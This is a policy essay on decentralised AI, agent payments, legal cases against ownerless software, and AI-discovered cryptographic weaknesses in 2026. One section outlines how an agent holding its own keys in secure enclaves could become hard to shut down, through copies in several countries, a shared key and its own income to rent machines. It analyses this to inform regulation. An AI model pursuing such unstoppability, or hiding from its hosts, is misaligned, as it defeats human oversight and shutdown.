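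Pluralis wants to keep its models from being copied. Each machine in its network holds only one part of a model, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes how to stop somebody from collecting the parts one by one. The network keeps changing neighbouring parts in ways that cancel out. Suppose one part multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 15. After a change, the first multiplies by 6 and the second by 2.5, which still gives 15. A thief who copied the first part before the change and the second part after it gets 7.5. In one test, turning mismatched parts into a working model took at least about 80% of the computation needed to train one from scratch.

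The purpose is commercial, since contributors can charge for a model that nobody can steal. Preventing theft also has safety value, because a stolen model is beyond anyone's control. But a regulator could not seize such a model or examine its weights, and could test it only by asking it questions. To shut it down, the regulator would have to persuade enough of the machines' owners to leave the network that at least one part of the model was missing.

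### Software that can pay its own bills

A trained model becomes an agent when somebody gives it tools and lets it act on its own, for example by buying data or renting computers. An agent can't easily open a bank account, because banks want to know which person or company they are dealing with. A blockchain account requires only a secret key, which software can generate in a fraction of a second.

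The payment standard x402, introduced by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2025, lets an agent pay from such an account on ordinary websites. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a message that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used.

1. The agent asks a website for something, say a weather forecast.
2. The website replies with the 402 message, a price and an account number.
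3. The agent signs a payment with its key and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The website, or a service acting for it, checks the signature, collects the money on the blockchain and sends the forecast.

The agent needs no subscription or card, so it can make purchases of a fraction of a cent. It can also make thousands of bad purchases before anybody notices, and usually can't reverse them. A careful owner would keep the agent's money in a smart contract that limits how much it can spend and on what.

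Websites and other agents also want to know whom they are trading with. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, sets up three public registers: one where agents sign up, one where customers leave ratings, and one where outside checkers record whether an agent did its work properly. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were final.

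The registers can show that today's agent holds the same key as the one that did good work last month, but not who is behind it. An agent that cheats can sign up again under another key, and its owner can create a hundred fake customers to praise it. Many agents also pass work to other agents, and Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that responsibility can get lost at each handover. A register for agents that handle serious money should therefore link each one to a person or company, even if only a court can learn the name.

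### An AI with sole control of its accounts

In 2024 Nous Research and Teleport, a team connected with the blockchain company Flashbots, tried to build an agent whose makers, unlike the owners of most agents, could not take back the key. They put the agent's program in a secure enclave with the logins for an email account and an account on X (formerly Twitter). Inside the enclave, the program replaced the passwords with ones it generated and created a key for its own Ethereum account. An attestation report let outsiders check which program was in control.

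This set-up gave outsiders good evidence that no person was secretly writing the posts, which is the usual worry about "autonomous" agents online. The makers also programmed the enclave to return the passwords after a week, so they gave up control only temporarily.

Even during that week, X could have stopped the agent by suspending the account. Whoever ran the machine could also have stopped it by turning the machine off, since an enclave can hide a key from the operator but can't prevent a shutdown.

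To be much harder to stop, an agent would need copies in several enclaves, on machines in different countries, and a way to share its key among them. It would also need enough income to rent new machines when it lost old ones. Allen and colleagues list both unstoppable agents and rogue smart contracts as dangers.

The agent's weak point is that it needs hardware. A capable AI model is far too large to run on a blockchain the way a smart contract does, so it has to run on AI chips whose owner can refuse to host it. The issuers of dollar-pegged coins could also freeze any of those coins it holds, though nobody can freeze ether. Hosts and issuers can use this control only if they know which customer is the agent, and an enclave makes that harder to find out.

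### Suing an organisation with no managers

Courts have dealt with people who tried to escape the law by handing a business over to software. The company bZeroX ran a service on Ethereum for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders transferred control to the holders of its voting tokens, organised as a DAO later renamed Ooki DAO. One founder told them this would leave regulators with nobody to give orders to.

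The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator for such bets, sued Ooki DAO anyway in September 2022. The agency delivered the legal papers through the help chatbot on the DAO's website and a post in the DAO's forum. The judge also made the agency serve the two founders, who held voting tokens. Nobody defended the DAO in court, and in June 2023 the judge fined the DAO $643,542 and ordered its website shut down.

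The regulator argued that everyone who voted with their tokens belonged to an unincorporated association and was responsible for what it did. One of its commissioners dissented, partly because this punishes people who take part in governance and rewards those who don't. In a separate case in 2023, another judge let people who had lost money in a hack argue that the token holders were business partners, each liable for the whole loss. People who vote on how a decentralised network trains or runs an AI model could face similar claims.

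Tornado Cash was a harder case because nobody voted on its main contracts. It is a set of smart contracts that mix many people's ether so outsiders can't tell whose money went where. In 2020, its developers gave up the power to change the main contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by imposing the sanctions. The law lets the Treasury block property, and the judges held that a smart contract nobody can change, remove or keep others from using is not property. The contracts kept working throughout the sanctions, which the Treasury lifted in March 2025.

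Two of the people who wrote them, however, were convicted. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering in 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

Courts can often find somebody to punish, but punishing them doesn't necessarily stop the software. For an agent that holds its own keys, the obvious defendants are whoever launched it and anyone who takes a share of its earnings. It would also be reasonable to sue a host that keeps running it after a warning. If the person who launched it is anonymous and its hosts can't see what they are running, a victim may have nobody to sue. Even if a victim wins in court, the court still can't reach the money inside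 the enclave.

Lawmakers would be sensible to settle this before such agents are common. They could make whoever launches an agent liable for the harm it does, even after giving up control, since that was the launcher's choice. They could also require large hosts to keep the power to shut down any program, including one they can't read. Neither rule would prevent private computing, because switching off an enclave doesn't reveal what is in it.

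### Does decentralisation make AI safer?

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's designer, made the best-known case for decentralisation in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He takes the dangers of AI seriously, including human extinction, but he also fears the usual remedy of letting a few trusted companies or governments build the most powerful systems under close supervision. Those few could watch everybody, would have little reason to give up their power, and might not deserve the trust. In nine polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any single group monopolise it. His followers are not a random sample, but the result is striking because they mostly like new technology.

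Buterin wants people to develop technologies that favour defence over attack faster, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking information. He argues that a society whose members can easily defend themselves doesn't need a powerful central authority to keep order. Many of the tools that help with AI audits also favour defence.

The case for calling training networks defensive is weaker, because they spread the ability to build models, which helps attackers as much as defenders. They offer some protection if a company cuts off its customers or a government takes over a company. But the dispute at Bittensor suggests that a few people can hold much of the power in these networks too, with fewer legal limits than a listed company faces.

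The argument against ownerless networks is that an operator is useful when something goes wrong. If a company's model starts helping people make weapons, the company can add a filter the same day or withdraw the model, and a court can order it to. On a network without an owner, many strangers have to agree on a remedy. Ethereum's community took weeks to rescue The DAO's funds, even with its own money at stake.

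This objection matters little for training at present, because Covenant-72B is much weaker than models that companies have released for anyone to download. Training DeepSeek-V3, one of those models, took about seven times as much computation. Strict rules for these networks would now burden hobbyists and researchers and make hardly anyone safer. The objection would be very strong against a network that could train a model near the frontier. It already applies to agents, since somebody could download a far more capable model than Covenant-72B, run it in an enclave and give it its own money.

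For the worst case, Buterin proposes controls on hardware rather than relying on decentralisation. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that the world might need a way to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to gain time in an emergency. Large AI machines would contain a chip that lets them run only with fresh signatures each week from three international bodies. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the three bodies could stop only all of the machines or none, and could not single out one country or company.

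That answers one of the main objections to chip licences, that a government could use them against its enemies, but it also makes the licences useless against a single smuggler or dangerous agent. The signatures would also have to reach the chips of every volunteer in a training network, as well as those in the big data centres. Otherwise, whoever had the most machines outside the pause would take the lead.

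## The weaknesses that AI found in cryptography in 2026

Buterin's emergency brake would work only if nobody but the three international bodies could produce their signatures. Chip licences, attestation reports and pause bonds also depend on signatures that nobody can forge. In 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind signatures and encryption. There is no public evidence that anyone has used these weaknesses in an attack, but they matter for every tool that relies on mathematics instead of trust in a company.

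### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in NIST's competition for new post-quantum signature methods and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in lattices, the regular patterns of points in many dimensions on which HAWK is based.

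The attack exploits a symmetry, a way of rearranging HAWK's lattice that leaves it unchanged. Earlier researchers had shown that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but had not established whether anyone could find one. One of the project's AI agents dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

The expected number of steps needed to recover a HAWK key of the smallest size fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For the two larger sizes, it fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², according to The Hacker News (2026), and both remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's strength but removed much of its appeal, and its designers withdrew it. No deployed product was at risk, and the attack doesn't work on other lattice schemes.

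Anthropic withheld very little. It told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June, then published the method with working code. NIST holds its cryptography competitions to find such flaws before anyone relies on a scheme. Human researchers had already broken an earlier candidate, SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

The same model sped up an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack works only on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and is still far from practical. The model took a week to find the speedup, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

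### A quantum attack on structured lattices

The next result concerned the methods meant to replace today's cryptography. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves, which still protect much of the internet, so NIST has standardised ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

Both are based on a problem called learning with errors. Someone picks secret numbers and publishes many equations about them, each slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, anyone could find the secrets with school algebra, but with hundreds of unknowns, the small errors build up and ruin the calculation.

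ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a structured version, in which the equations share their coefficients. If the first equation has the coefficients 4, 7, 1 and 9, the second has −9, 4, 7 and 1, and so on. Four numbers therefore determine all 16 coefficients, and 1,024 numbers determine about a million. This keeps the keys small, but the pattern might help an attacker.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results by an internal version of Claude. One showed that the pattern helps an attacker with a quantum computer. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

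Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the running time of the attack at roughly n^(poly(k) × log n), where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows far more slowly than an exponential. Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies 2ⁿ by a number with 309 digits, but multiplies n^(log₂ n) by only about two million.

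ML-KEM and ML-DSA are safe from the attack for now because they keep n at 256 and gain strength by raising k, which makes the attack much slower. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break their smallest versions. Anthropic also reported no better attack using ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices.

The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but can't say whether it will ever threaten practical systems. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older methods. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations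 that already use the standards to change nothing yet, because a rushed switch was more likely to expose their data than the attack was.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more alarmed. Before he had seen the paper, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that some of the main post-quantum methods were not really post-quantum. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an update in which he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the computation that a larger k requires. It now looks as if Aaronson was right to ask, when NIST chose these methods, why it didn't accept larger keys in return for a less structured problem.

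The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI's models sounded even worse for cryptography, but it does not necessarily make secret keys easier to find. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anyone can rewrite the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT problem, but the problem has far more variables than the key has bits. If a 128-bit key became a problem with 100,000 variables, a method that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ of them, far more than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys.

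The refutation therefore doesn't break deployed ciphers, but it removes one reason to believe that certain problems must take exponential time. CIRG mentions attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation to run slightly faster than exponential time on ordinary computers.

### Weaknesses that the public can't examine

On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA nevertheless urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The NSA's guidance told them to remove several methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use.

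That list doesn't necessarily show what the companies found, because the guidance does not say that anyone has weakened those methods, and the government doesn't approve them for such networks anyway. The guidance even suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and have always been there. The companies did not name the affected methods and are keeping their techniques and the exact discovery dates secret. They say the flaws don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers, although Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, had linked the NSA's call to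 those papers.

No outside panel has published a review of these findings. The closest to one is a briefing by Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had learned of them from the United States through classified channels. He told reporters that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work, and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

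### What each tool depends on

Most signatures in use today depend on an elliptic-curve version of the discrete logarithm problem. In a simpler version that is easier to solve, the signer picks a secret number, say 7, calculates 3⁷ = 2,187, divides by 17 and publishes the remainder, 11. That calculation is easy, but an outsider who sees 11 has to search for the power that produced it. With large enough numbers, the search becomes hopeless for an ordinary computer.

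The table shows which problem each tool depends on, but not which tools the undisclosed findings affect. The entries on replacements come partly from the NSA's list of approved methods, which Stern (2026) presented in March.

| Tool | Mathematical problem | Standard replacement | Difficulty of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures on Bitcoin and Ethereum | Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | ML-DSA, or signatures built from hashes | High: the network must agree, and every owner must move to a new key |
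| Attestation keys in chips | Usually the same | ML-DSA | Moderate if new firmware is enough, very high if it takes a new chip |
| Compact zero-knowledge proofs | Usually the same | None from NIST, but proof systems built from hashes exist | Moderate: new software and larger proofs |
| Homomorphic encryption | Usually structured lattices | None from NIST; unstructured lattices are a slower fallback | High: it is already very slow |
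| Hash commitments | Finding two files with the same hash | SHA-384, SHA-512 and SHA-3 are approved | Low, if the owner publishes a new hash in time |

Replacing elliptic-curve signatures with ML-DSA is both a practical and a political problem for blockchains. A typical elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes and the smallest ML-DSA signature 2,420, so each block would hold far fewer transactions. People who have lost their keys can't move their money to a new one, so the network would have to either freeze their accounts or leave them open to theft by anyone who can forge a signature. This change would affect every account, whereas the DAO rescue involved a single fund.

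Hashes look the safest because they have no neat algebraic structure to exploit. Anthropic reported that Claude had improved attacks on two of them, SHA-1 and Poseidon, but by less than a factor of ten. Careful engineers had already abandoned SHA-1, but many zero-knowledge systems use Poseidon because its hashes take little computation to prove. The secret sharing that hospitals can use to add up their cases is safer still, since its security doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve.

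### The gap in the advice on homomorphic encryption

CIRG writes that the new attack applies to some versions of Ring-LWE, the structured problem behind most homomorphic encryption, but its statement doesn't discuss homomorphic encryption itself. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, comes closer to addressing whether homomorphic encryption is at risk. She writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten today's deployed systems. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, so she has a commercial interest in its security.

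She agrees with the panel about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but homomorphic encryption uses different settings. ML-KEM has two to four blocks (k), each of size 256 (n). Homomorphic schemes often use a single block with an n of 32,768 or more, because long calculations need the larger size. The new attack gains most when n is large and k is small, so both settings leave these schemes exposed.

An attacker would still need a large quantum computer to break them, and a formula of this kind leaves out constants that can be enormous. But a homomorphic scheme needs its own estimate of how hard it would be to attack, because CIRG's estimates for the two standards are of little use for judging that. Hospitals should ask for such an estimate before they send out encrypted genomes.

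### Forging a report and reading an old secret

A break in a signature method and a break in an encryption method do damage at different times. Suppose somebody learns in 2032 to forge the signatures that chips put on attestation reports. An impostor could then pretend to be a secure enclave and collect an evaluator's questions without physically attacking a server, which forgery requires today. An evaluator who had switched to a new signature method in 2031 would be safe, because she would no longer accept the old signatures.

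Switching to a new encryption method, however, does not protect data that an adversary has already copied. If a spy recorded a model's encrypted weights on their way to an enclave in 2026 and learned to break the encryption in 2032, he could read them then, even if the method had been replaced in 2031. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later.

American policy reflects the difference. An executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to new methods of agreeing on keys, and until 2031 for signatures, according to Matishak and Martin. Ryan gives the same reason for the slower spread of post-quantum signatures.

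Old signatures can still be a problem when they are used as evidence. Once anyone can forge a tester's signature, a developer could produce a favorable audit report dated 2026, or claim that a damning one was fake. The tester can easily prevent both by putting the hashes of all her old reports into a public log before the signature method fails. A court can then ignore any report that isn't in the log.

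The secrecy of many zero-knowledge proofs doesn't depend on a computational problem being hard to solve. A later break in one of these proof systems would let cheaters prove false statements, but it would not reveal the model weights behind an old proof.

### Keys, contracts and secrets that have to last

The usual defence against a broken cryptographic method is agility, which means building systems so that engineers can quickly swap one method for another. But AI governance often needs systems that are hard to change, because a chip's owner must not be able to change the chip's rules, and a losing party must not be able to change the terms of a bond.

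The conflict is clearest in chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to spread thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip, each of which checks a licence before the chip can work. The blocks check elliptic-curve signatures against public keys that the factory fixes permanently in the circuits. This stops a smuggler from replacing the keys, but it also stops the manufacturer from replacing a broken signature method. Anyone who could calculate the licensing authority's private key from its public key could issue unlimited licences without stealing anything.

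The timetable makes this worse. Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this kind take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035, after the 2031 deadline for federal agencies to move their most important systems off such signatures.

A designer could build in a signature method that depends only on hashes. The NSA recommends two for software and firmware, LMS and XMSS. Both combine many one-time keys in a Merkle tree, so each master key can sign only a limited number of messages. A single LMS tree can produce at most about 33 million signatures, while 90-day licences for the world's 20.2 million AI chips would use about 82 million a year. Engineers can link trees together to get more signatures. Buterin's brake would need far fewer, because every machine accepts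 the same signature each week. A tree of 1,024 one-time keys would last each signing body nearly 20 years.

Smart contracts have a similar problem. A contract that pays out an $8 billion bond when three of five arbitrators sign will also pay out if someone forges three signatures, even if its code has no bugs. The parties could let the arbitrators register new keys, but then a thief with three of the old keys could register his own. Giving the contract an end date is simpler. A one-year pause doesn't need a contract that lasts for decades, and the parties can use a newer signature scheme when they renew it. A contract that nobody can change or close would stay exposed to forgery.

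Secrets are the hardest case because nobody can recall a copy. Data must stay secret for x years, the owner needs y years to change cryptographic methods, and an attack arrives in z years. If x + y is greater than z, data sent just before the change are at risk. An AI model that will be obsolete in two years, from a company that can switch in six months, is at risk only if the attack comes within two and a half years. A child's genome that should stay private for 80 years, held by a hospital that needs five years to switch, is at risk from any attack in the next 85. Privacy tools are most attractive for data like the genome, but no cryptographer can honestly promise secrecy for that long.

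The official deadlines cover few of these cases. The June order is for federal agencies, and the NSA's requirement that new purchases resist quantum computers, which starts on 1 January 2027, is for national security systems. Neither deadline applies to a hospital, a blockchain or a chip maker with private customers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole working life, so a careless purchase today may mean replacing the hardware later.

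### Who decides what the public learns

Anthropic published the HAWK attack about a month after telling HAWK's designers. It gave reviewers of the lattice papers two weeks. Rumours spread during those weeks, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA. Aaronson did not understand why the company didn't release the paper once the rumours had started.

Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive and one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until the hash of one matched. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it.

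The December weaknesses are a harder case because people rely on the affected methods now. Publishing the details could enable anyone with the means to carry out an attack. But while the details stay secret, two companies and a government decide what everybody else may know. An engineer choosing a signature method for a new contract can't tell whether the one she uses today is among those affected.

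The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and an unpublished weakness helps with both. Before accepting a treaty whose inspections rely on older digital signatures, China would have to consider that Washington might already know how to forge them. Using only the new standards would reduce that worry, though China may not fully trust standards that an American agency chose.

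Anthropic and OpenAI defend their testing by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American laboratories are not the only ones looking. Goldwasser likewise distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing down research, which she thinks would not stop adversaries. The HAWK attack supports their argument, because if a researcher who is not a specialist can halve the strength of a well-studied scheme for $100,000, other people will soon find similar weaknesses, and some will keep them secret.

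That is a strong argument for testing and for withholding the attack methods while people switch, but a much weaker one for withholding the dates. Without the dates, outsiders can't judge whether the companies reported the flaws as promptly as they say, or how long the government waited before warning the public. The companies could avoid helping attackers by publishing a cryptographic commitment to a dated account now and revealing the account once most systems have changed.

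CIRG has also asked AI companies to report what they tried to break, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent. A list of methods that survived a serious attack by the best unreleased models would be very useful to anyone designing a chip or a contract to last ten years. However, if the list covered most methods in common use, its gaps could reveal what the companies are trying to hide.
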